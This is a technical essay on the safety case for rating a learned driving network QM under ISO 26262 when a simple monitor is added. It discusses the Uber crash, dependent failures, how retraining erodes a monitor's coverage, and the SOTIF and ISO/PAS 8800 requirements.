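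The software spent most of this time trying to classify the pedestrian, labelling her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each new label it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was to verify the hazard or find another path, or the operator was to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

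After the pause, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Besides the pause, Uber limited how quickly the deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. After the crash, Uber raised this limit to 20. With the new limit and no pause, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 10 metres per second instead of 17, if she had still been in its path.

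The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a separate monitor, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misinterpreted each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, by slowing the car enough for her to move out of the way, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

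The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with a decision not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed priority rules with Volvo so that the emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and at such speeds a car needs much less distance to stop and has more time to confirm an alarm.

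Manufacturers make a similar compromise in production cars. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to request emergency braking. The NTSB explains that radar can mistake a bridge for an obstacle, so manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for stationary vehicles that only the radar has detected.

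A new US standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires emergency braking to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Between that speed and about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. The motorway car travels at 108 km/h, so meeting this standard would not be enough to establish the third premise. Late braking is still valuable. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit an obstacle at 39 mph if it started braking at the last point from which a car at 62 mph could stop in time. Braking would reduce the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

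### Investigations of false braking

False alarms have caused crashes too. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded its investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may stop them for objects that are not there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports that may relate to the defect, including 24 of a crash, 13 of an alleged injury and one of a death. Daimler stated that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce the speed by 5 mph (8 km/h). Trucks of the same models with a different supplier's braking system had a significantly lower rate of claims, which suggests that the design matters considerably. A smaller investigation, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers 101,066 Volkswagen Atlas cars, with 187 reports and one crash.

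The regulator reached a milder conclusion about Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation covering 695,000 cars. It examined cases in which the cruise control or driver assistance, rather than the emergency braking, slowed the car for no apparent reason. Complaints and field reports covered about 25,900 cars. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, but the investigators identified no collisions and found a "low demonstrated hazard".

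These counts depend on who complains and what the manufacturer records, so they do not measure how often each system brakes falsely. But they fit the expectation that short or moderate braking is much less dangerous than a full stop. If the motorway car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for only half a second, the gap to the car behind shrinks by about 5 metres before its driver reacts.

When a false alarm made a Tesla brake, the driver typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so its monitor must detect the false alarm and release the brakes in time. If the designers require a person to confirm that the car can continue, one false alarm can leave the car stopped in a motorway lane.

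## Whether the monitor and the learned component fail independently

The fourth premise of the argument for QM is that the monitor and the learned component do not fail together, now or after retraining. A monitor that brakes in time and rarely brakes without a reason is still useless if the spray that hides a lorry from the network also blinds the monitor's sensor. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement only between sufficiently independent elements, and they check that independence with an analysis of dependent failures (Part 9, Clause 7).

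### Looking for shared causes

The analysis of dependent failures covers cascading failures, which spread from one element to the other, and common-cause failures, in which one event makes both fail. Engineers go through a list of possible triggers, decide which could occur in their design, add a measure against each and check that the measures work. An annex to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 Part 9 provides a framework for finding these triggers.

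*DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, is a checklist for assessing whether two programs fail independently. It covers shared resources (such as libraries, memory and the operating system), shared inputs, messages between the programs, and side effects such as deadlocks. If a decomposition requires diverse software, engineers also consider whether both programs come from the same people, tools or cultural background. The list suits conventional software and has no entry for training data or weather.

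For the motorway car, the analysis also has to cover those two:

| What both depend on | How both can fail | Separation measure |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor | Dirt on the lens hides the lorry from both | Give the monitor its own sensor, based on a different physical principle |
| Speed signal | A reading that is too low makes both underestimate the stopping distance | Give the monitor a second speed measurement |
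| Power and clock | A voltage dip or clock fault stops both computers | Use separate supplies and clocks |
| Processor | A larger retrained network takes up the monitor's computing time | Use separate chips, or enforce memory and time limits |
| Map | Both follow a lane that roadworks have moved | Let the monitor locate the lane with its own sensor |
| Training data | Neither has learned to recognise an overturned lorry | Use separate data, or a monitor without learned parts |
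| Requirements | Both teams assume that nobody drives the wrong way | Have a separate team analyse the hazards |
| Weather | Spray blinds the camera and the range sensor | Combine different types of sensor, and slow down or stop in bad weather |

Engineers can easily overlook the speed signal. If it reads 15 metres per second when the car is travelling at 30, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 22 metres instead of 81. The monitor then lets the car hit the lorry, even though its range sensor measured the gap correctly.

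On a shared computer, such a signal may pass through QM software before it reaches the monitor. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) recommends comparing the signal with another source or with earlier values. A program can also store a value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and compare the copies to check whether other software has overwritten one. At ASIL C and D, engineers typically need a hardware memory protection unit. These measures can slow the computer down.

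Duplicate components can still fail together. Many safety processors have two cores that run the same program in lockstep while a circuit compares their results. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent failure analysis for safety critical IP and SoCs* points out that a systematic error can affect both cores, which then produce the same wrong result, so the comparison doesn't detect the error. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives a similar example of duplicate networks that can both fail because of a fault in the camera they share.

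### Rain, slippery roads and stationary objects

Engineers know how to solve the problems of shared power supplies and memory. Werling and colleagues write that technical measures can often remove common causes of hardware and software faults, but that common causes of poor performance can only be reduced. Using different types of sensor helps, but radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object, such as the broken-down lorry, from the background.

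Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Suppose it cuts the range of the monitor's sensor from 150 metres to 100. Under the time budget worked out earlier, the monitor needs to detect the lorry at 77 metres on a dry road and at 134 metres on a wet one. An engineer who checked the shorter range only on a dry road, and the wet road only with the full range, would find both acceptable. But rain causes both conditions at once, which leaves the range 34 metres too short.

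A slippery road can also make the fallback action fail. Werling and colleagues describe a car designed to stop safely if its steering control fails. If the steering fails because the road is slippery, braking is less effective too, and the car may not stop in time.

### Multiplying two failure rates

The usual calculation for a monitored network ignores all of this. Suppose the network creates one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in 10 million hours. This calculation is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Developers would have to drive about 30 million hours without an accident to demonstrate that rate directly with 95% confidence. If they test the parts separately, they need about 30,000 hours without a dangerous situation for the network and 3,000 dangerous situations without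 a miss for the monitor.

The multiplication is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the situations that the network creates than the ones in its own test. Let f be the rate of dangerous situations, m the share that the monitor normally misses, and β the share with a cause that blinds both. The accident rate is then

r = f · (β + (1 − β) · m)

| Share of dangerous situations with a cause that blinds both | One accident every |
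|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours |
| 5% | 196,000 hours |

At 5%, accidents are about 50 times as frequent as the simple multiplication suggests. Improving the monitor so that it missed only one in 10,000 of the other situations would hardly help, raising the interval between accidents from 196,000 hours to 200,000.

Testers who put obstacles in front of the car on a clear day measure m but not β. To measure β, they have to test the monitor in situations where the network fails, which are rare if the network works well.

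For this reason, engineers who model whole architectures tend to assume a value. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for driverless motorway cars, three of which include a monitor. It assumed that 12.5% of the failures of complex components have a common cause, and that simple components such as voters and switches are immune to common causes. Changing the 12.5% made almost no difference to how often each design ended in a safe or an unsafe state in the long run. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model only represents components that break down at a constant rate. It does not cover cases where two working components both fail to detect the same type of lorry.

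### Separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a voter selects the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running each of 27 versions, written by programmers at two universities, on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer on more than 99% of the inputs. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

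In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind these failures and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent such faults.

Programs can fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two detectors each miss one lorry in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one lorry in a million. Now suppose 1% of lorries are hard to detect, each detector misses one in ten of these, and neither misses an easy one. Each still misses one lorry in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000 (0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1), which is 100 times as often. This happens even though, for any given hard lorry, a miss by one detector doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

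Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. They had limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set. A monitor also differs from a driving network much more than these programs differed from each other, because it performs a simpler calculation, often with a different sensor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a monitor and a network will fail together, but it does show that developing them separately is weak evidence that they won't.

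At the reliability that vehicles need, further testing cannot settle whether the monitor and the learned component fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

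The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that N-version programming has become popular again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model might share even more errors than versions written by different people, so a manufacturer should not count several generated monitors as independent without testing whether they fail together.

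### Separately trained networks

Different networks are likely to make errors on the same hard inputs. A lorry that is half hidden, covered in snow or lying on its side is hard for any network that has learned from ordinary traffic. Separate training can reduce the number of shared errors. In the BMW example by Werling and colleagues, the developers train separate neural networks for the radar, camera and lidar channels, each on its own data. They also check the training software for errors, because a fault there could affect all three networks.

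The researchers do not assume that this makes the channels independent. They treat the driving scenario, such as one with a stationary obstacle, as a common cause and estimate how well each sensor performs in it. If they identify another common cause, they divide the data by that cause and estimate the failure probabilities for each part. They acknowledge that the dependence between failures is difficult to estimate because failures are rare.

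Independence is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose developers test two networks on the same 100,000 lorries, and each misses 100. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same lorry 0.1 times on average, so even three joint misses would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. If the developers found none, the true joint rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, or 30 times the rate expected under independence.

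Some designs that look diverse combine their signals early. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes a separate encoder (the part of a network that turns raw data into an internal representation) for each type of sensor, and compares this separation to the absence of common-cause failures that ISO 26262 requires. But all the encoders feed a single shared representation. The proposed implementation also projects the lidar points onto the camera image and aligns the two before a single network processes them, so a calibration error could corrupt both kinds of data. The paper leaves verifying that the representations are independent to future work.

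Werling and colleagues also considered whether redundancy would let them lower the integrity level of each channel. They concluded that ISO 26262 does not allow this, because each channel would have to meet the original requirement by itself, and none detects obstacles reliably enough. All three channels in their example therefore keep the original level, ASIL B. This conclusion follows the stricter of the two possible readings of the decomposition rule. Under that reading, a perception network cannot be rated QM(D), however independent its monitor is.

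### Retraining the network under an unchanged monitor

Even a monitor that shares nothing with the network can become less effective when developers improve the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They describe multiplying rates from separate tests of the network and the monitor as illusory, because the monitor's coverage depends on which dangerous situations the network creates.

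Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and reward in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used a lidar, which the controller did not, and conventional software that tracked objects over two successive readings. It applied the brakes if the car was too close to an object for their relative speed.

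Each controller drove the same 2,400 trips, 600 at each of four traffic levels. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or both. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers first recorded each trip without the monitor. They then replayed the controller's actions exactly and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and kept the dangerous situation from arising. They calculated coverage as the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

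In default traffic, the results were:

| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The monitor made every controller safer, and the car was safer with C5 than with C1. Of the two best controllers, C5 crashed 42% less often than C2 without the monitor, but this advantage disappeared once the monitor was switched on. The monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre with C2 and only 0.165 with C5, while the number it failed to prevent was slightly higher with C5. In effect, the extra training had removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

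The same happened at the other traffic levels:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 | Change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
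| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

The fall in coverage is more certain than the rise in crashes. Each controller had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, so a 4% difference could easily be due to chance, and even an 18% difference is not conclusive by itself. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in coverage, which was 14 to 19 percentage points at all four levels.

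Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. Their car was immature, and without the monitor even the best controller crashed about every three kilometres in default traffic. They used a single sequence of training stages, ignored how severe the crashes were, and set up the test so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. They offer the experiment only as proof that the effect can occur, which means a safety argument cannot simply assume that it is rare or impossible.

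No later experiment appears to have repeated the study with a more mature controller. The 2026 model by Drago and colleagues, which shares an author with that study, gives each component a fixed failure rate and so cannot show the effect of retraining.

### Why coverage falls

The monitor's coverage is an average over different types of dangerous situation. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of the situations that the network creates, and the monitor averts a share cᵢ of that type, then

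c = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ

Retraining changes the shares wᵢ even if every cᵢ stays the same. Suppose the motorway car's monitor prevents 99% of collisions with vehicles ahead but only half of those with vehicles that cut in from the side.

| Per million hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations with vehicles ahead | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations with vehicles cutting in | 10 | 14 |
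| Coverage | 94% | 70% |
| Accidents | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The retrained network creates 76% fewer dangerous situations, but the car has 20% more accidents.

Developers could partly solve this problem by measuring coverage for each type separately and recalculating the average after every retraining. The method fails if retraining also changes the situations within a type, for example because the new network approaches other vehicles faster. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which is much more work than testing them separately. Cheng and Yan point out in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* that fine-tuning a perception network can also invalidate an earlier safety verification of the network alone.

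Training the network on the monitor's alarms might make the problem worse. The alarms include only situations that the monitor detects, so the network would learn to avoid those situations, while the ones that the monitor misses would remain. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility as a question for future research. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues designed reports obstacles that the network missed, partly so that the reports can be used to improve the network.

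### A monitor that may be perfect

If the monitor is simple enough, developers can avoid estimating coverage altogether. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with a complex channel A, which certainly contains faults, and a channel B so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. They ask how probable it is that B is imperfect, instead of how often B fails. If p is the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and q the probability that B is imperfect, then

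probability that the system fails ≤ p · q

The system can fail only if B is imperfect, and at worst an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. These can be multiplied because whether B contains a flaw does not depend on what happens on the road. A failure of A suggests a hard situation, in which an imperfect B is more likely to fail too, but it does not change whether B is perfect.

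The same reasoning applies to rates per hour. If the motorway car's network creates one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours, and an assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the expected accident rate is at most one per million hours. For that bound to fall to one per 100 million hours, the ASIL D target for random hardware failures, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such confidence.

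The expected rate also does not show a risk to the whole fleet. Every car runs the same monitor software, so a 1% chance of a flaw is a 1% chance that every car has it. If they do all have it, then in the worst case each car has an accident every 10,000 hours.

The assessor also does not know p and q exactly, and the same doubt can apply to both. For example, if the specification might be wrong, both the network and the monitor could be worse than they seem. Later work handles this with more cautious assumptions. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also relax the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure probability so small that it makes practically no difference.

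Few monitors could support a claim of perfection. The 32-line lidar monitor by Jackson and colleagues, whose code they proved correct by hand, is a plausible candidate, but a learned monitor is not, because its developers already know that it sometimes fails. Even for the lidar monitor, the claim can cover only solid objects above a certain size, in conditions where the lidar works. Within these limits, retraining the network cannot reduce the monitor's coverage, so developers only need to measure how often the new network creates dangerous situations. Outside them, the bound does not apply, and developers have to count the remaining dangerous situations again each time they retrain the network.

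## Hazards that the QM label leaves open

Suppose an overhead sign shows a red cross above the motorway car's lane because the road surface ahead has collapsed. The network never learned what the cross means and proposes to continue. The monitor's range sensor detects no obstacle because the hole is below the road surface, so the monitor accepts the proposal. Under the fifth premise of the argument for QM, other safety work has to cover every such hazard that the monitor does not.

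The QM label is not evidence that anyone has done this work, because the label concerns only malfunctions and every part of this car works as built. The relevant documents are ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles.

### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes how harm can arise without a fault. A triggering condition, a specific feature of a driving scenario, activates a functional insufficiency in some element. That element then produces an output insufficiency, which can lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour, alone or together with errors in other elements. Here the red cross is the triggering condition, the network's proposal to carry on is the output insufficiency, and driving towards the hole is the hazardous behaviour.

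A monitor can break this chain between the network's output and the car's behaviour. ISO calls a functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it causes such behaviour only together with insufficiencies in other elements. The same gap in a network's training can be either, depending on the architecture. When the network misses a broken-down lorry, the car hits it only if the monitor fails to prevent the crash, so the insufficiency is multiple-point. The network's failure to understand the red cross is single-point, because no other element makes up for it.

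### Severity and controllability without exposure

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines how engineers evaluate risk under ISO 21448. Engineers estimate severity and controllability as in ISO 26262, but consider only whether each is zero. They leave out exposure and assign no ASIL. If either severity or controllability is zero, they document the evidence. Otherwise they must set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. The ASIL table starts at S1 and C1, so all 18 of its QM cells have nonzero severity and controllability. An event can therefore be rated QM under ISO 26262 and still need an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 if a functional insufficiency can cause it.

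Engineers have a good reason to ignore exposure, at least when deciding which hazards to examine. A random fault does harm only if it happens to coincide with a dangerous situation, whereas the situation itself can trigger a functional insufficiency. Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center object that the standard gives no reason for ignoring exposure, and they regard the simplified scheme as a step back from the ASIL table.

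Suppose a car spends 1% of its driving time on roads beside a motorway, in six-minute stretches. A random fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours will coincide with such a stretch about once in a million hours. A network that mistakes all these roads for the motorway will err on every stretch, or once in ten hours.

Exposure can still matter later in the analysis. In the method that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, the acceptance criterion limits how likely the car is to behave dangerously in a given situation, and the limit depends on how often the situation occurs. ISO 21448 also allows developers to consider exposure when planning how much to test. A rare situation may therefore need less testing, but its rarity does not exempt it from analysis.

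An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn an acceptance criterion into a limit for one kind of hazardous behaviour. If A is the acceptable rate of a given harm and R the rate of the behaviour, then

A = R · P(dangerous scenario) · P(no control) · P(severity)

The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm, that nobody averts the outcome, and that the harm is as severe as the criterion assumes. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one severe injury in 100 million hours from driving in closed lanes. One closed lane in ten contains something dangerous, nobody on board can intervene, and half of the crashes cause severe injuries. The permitted rate is then

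R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 · 1 · 0.5) = 2 · 10⁻⁷ per hour

The car is permitted to drive in a closed lane at most once per five million hours. To demonstrate this on the road with 95% confidence, the developers would need to test-drive for about 15 million hours without a single case.

Putze and colleagues point out that the annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the car. For example, a system that prefers motorways will encounter some scenarios more often than one that avoids motorways. Also, several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm, so developers have to add up their contributions.

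Besides meeting the acceptance criterion, developers must show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. Good average coverage does not satisfy this condition. If developers know that the network misses people in wheelchairs and that the monitor brakes too late for them, they cannot offset this against the lorries for which it brakes in time.

Even so, ISO 21448 has few mandatory requirements, and Putze and colleagues found that developers may evaluate every risk qualitatively. They have to consider the red cross, but the standard sets no numerical limit on how often the car may ignore it. Manufacturers can still hardly avoid the analysis, because UN Regulation 157 requires assessors of automated lane-keeping systems to be competent in ISO 21448, and German approval rules for autonomous driving accept compliance with the standard as the state of the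 art.

### A QM function that offers hands-off driving

Abbaspour and colleagues wrote their paper to counter what they call a persistent misunderstanding, that components rated QM cannot cause SOTIF hazards. In their example, a driving assistant lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A learned perception function detects whether the car is on one. While the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the function wrongly reports that it is on the motorway. The assistant offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The assistant then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

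Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires developers to assess the residual risk, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. The researchers did not calculate this risk, but assumed that it exceeded the acceptance criterion in order to show what would follow.

What followed was a requirement to use diverse sensing to check that the car is where hands-off driving is permitted. From this they derived nine requirements for the perception function, including these:

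| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Combine at least GPS, camera and radar |
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of 5 metres, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather |
| Reliability | Judge the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Confidence | Compute a confidence score more than five times a second; below 0.80, request a driver alert and controlled braking within 100 milliseconds |
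| Drift | If the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |
| Map | Update the map at least every 24 hours, or confirm the position with a sufficiently complete offline map |

Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, and developers should not adopt its thresholds unchanged. One requirement sets an accuracy of 99%, which allows 180 errors an hour at five classifications a second, but it also permits only one error in ten hours. Slowing to 10 km/h because of a small position error would itself be dangerous on a fast road.

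The hazard rating is also open to doubt. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that hands-off driving weakens the assumption that the driver will intervene in time. If that raised the controllability rating from C2 to C3, the table would give ASIL A instead of QM. Their main conclusion would still hold, because no ASIL sets a limit on how often the function mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway.

### Does the conclusion apply to a monitored network?

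The perception function in this example is QM because of its hazard rating, and no monitor is involved. Abbaspour and colleagues call for a full SOTIF assessment of every AI perception component, whatever its rating, but they do not examine a component that is QM because it has a monitor.

The case for an assessment is even stronger for the motorway car. Its collision with the lorry is rated S3 and C3, and assigning the safety requirement to a monitor changes neither rating. But the monitor can change the result of the assessment, because the residual risk is what remains after the monitor has acted, whereas in the hands-off example only the driver can prevent the perception error from causing a crash.

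The developers have to keep f · (1 − c) below the limit R, where f is the rate at which the network creates dangerous situations and c is the monitor's coverage, the fraction of those situations it catches. Suppose R is again one in five million hours and the network creates one dangerous situation with a vehicle ahead every 10,000 hours. The monitor must then miss fewer than one in 500 of these situations. If it does, the network needs no improvement for this hazard unless retraining raises f or lowers c.

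For the red cross, c is zero, so the network alone has to meet the limit. Its developers therefore need requirements, data and tests for lane signals. Abbaspour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the hands-off function.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), provides the framework for such requirements. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies, but leaves the hazard analysis to those standards. It applies to AI that performs a vehicle function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, including learned monitors.

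*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects road signs. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and sits on the British committee that follows the relevant ISO work. The table's first five rows summarise Hawkins' account, and the last follows Abbaspour and colleagues.

| Area | What the developers have to do |
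|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or a possible cause of error, and report where the AI system falls short |
| Architecture and development | Define measures that meet the requirements and reduce the risk from remaining errors, and argue that the measures are effective |
| Data | Look for gaps in the datasets that could affect safety, and specify how to prevent or mitigate them |
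| Verification | Test the AI components alone and together, with pass/fail criteria, and validate the result in the surrounding system |
| Assurance argument | Connect the requirements, measures and evidence in a case that the AI system is safe |
| Operation | Monitor the system in use, respond to new risks, and approve any modified version again before release |

A monitor can count as an architectural measure. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists architectural redundancy and monitoring of the environment among its examples of such measures. Hawkins describes a simple case in which a step before the network rejects images that are too dark or noisy and can trigger a safe state in the surrounding system.

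The requirements allow a monitor to reduce the work on the network in two ways. Developers may choose architectural measures, development measures or both, so a monitor can replace some of the effort to perfect the network. They must also report the network's known insufficiencies to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system, who can add a monitor to deal with them.

The second possibility affects the performance target. In Hawkins' example, the network has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. This figure depends on how many missed signs the vehicle's safety analysis permits, the car's stopping distance, and how many images the car uses for each decision. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 10,000, and a map-based monitor catches 99% of the signs that the network misses. The network may then miss one sign in 100.

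The developers still have to show that it achieves this easier target. Hawkins's requirements for data, verification and the assurance argument make no exception for monitored components. The training images in the example came from German roads, but the car was to drive in the UK, so the developers had to remove signs that do not occur there. They also found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones. Both steps would have been necessary even with a monitor.

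A manufacturer could try to avoid these duties altogether by allocating the whole safety requirement to the monitor. ISO/PAS 8800 applies if developers allocate safety requirements to the AI technology, as they do in an ASIL decomposition, where the network has a requirement at QM(D). If the network has no safety requirement, the manufacturer can argue that the document does not apply.

This argument is weak for a network that drives. The uses covered in ISO's introduction include usage level C from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The network will also receive a safety requirement if the SOTIF analysis identifies a hazard that only the network can control, such as the red cross. The exemption therefore works only if the monitor and other measures already cover every hazard, which the fifth premise assumes.

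The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 remains the published version. A proposed successor, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements, but ISO abandoned it on 16 March 2026. Companies have been slow to adopt ISO/PAS 8800. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) analysed twelve interviews with practitioners and researchers. Some knew the document, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer who labels a network QM cannot assume that someone else in the company is applying ISO/PAS 8800.

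### Why the monitor needs its own SOTIF analysis

Supporters of the QM assignment can reply that a monitor reacts to behaviour, whatever its cause. If the network's output would drive the vehicle into a lorry, the monitor brakes whether the cause is a flipped bit or a gap in the training data. ISO 21448 supports this view, since its definition of fallback includes a response to potentially hazardous behaviour as well as to failures and detected insufficiencies. For the hazards it covers, a good monitor therefore protects against both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, and the developers need not find every flaw in the network.

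ASIL D development addresses the monitor's malfunctions, but if the monitor's range sensor detects a dark lorry only at 60 metres, the monitor brakes too late even though it works as built. Its developers therefore have to search for triggering conditions, such as dark surfaces, spray and low obstacles, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Assigning the safety requirement to the monitor also moves much of the SOTIF analysis there.

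The reply also doesn't cover hazards outside the monitor's condition. In the hands-off example, a distance monitor would detect no problem as long as the road ahead was clear. A monitor that compared the car's position with a map might catch the error, and several of the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derived amount to such a monitor. But if the two roads are only a few metres apart, GPS may not be accurate enough to distinguish them. The monitor would then need to recognise the road with a camera, which could make it depend on learned perception as well.

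Foreseeable misuse can create hazards even when the network and the monitor both behave as intended. One of ISO's examples is a passenger who unfastens the seat belt while the car is driving itself. If the monitor then brakes hard for a lorry, it prevents the collision but may throw the passenger forward. A seat-belt check before and during the journey would reduce this risk, but the integrity levels of the network and the monitor don't show whether the car has one.

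For the motorway car, the developers can test the fifth premise one hazard at a time:

| Hazardous behaviour | Does the distance monitor cover it? | What else could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into a broken-down lorry | Yes, if it detects the lorry in time | Nothing further, if the measured residual risk is acceptable |
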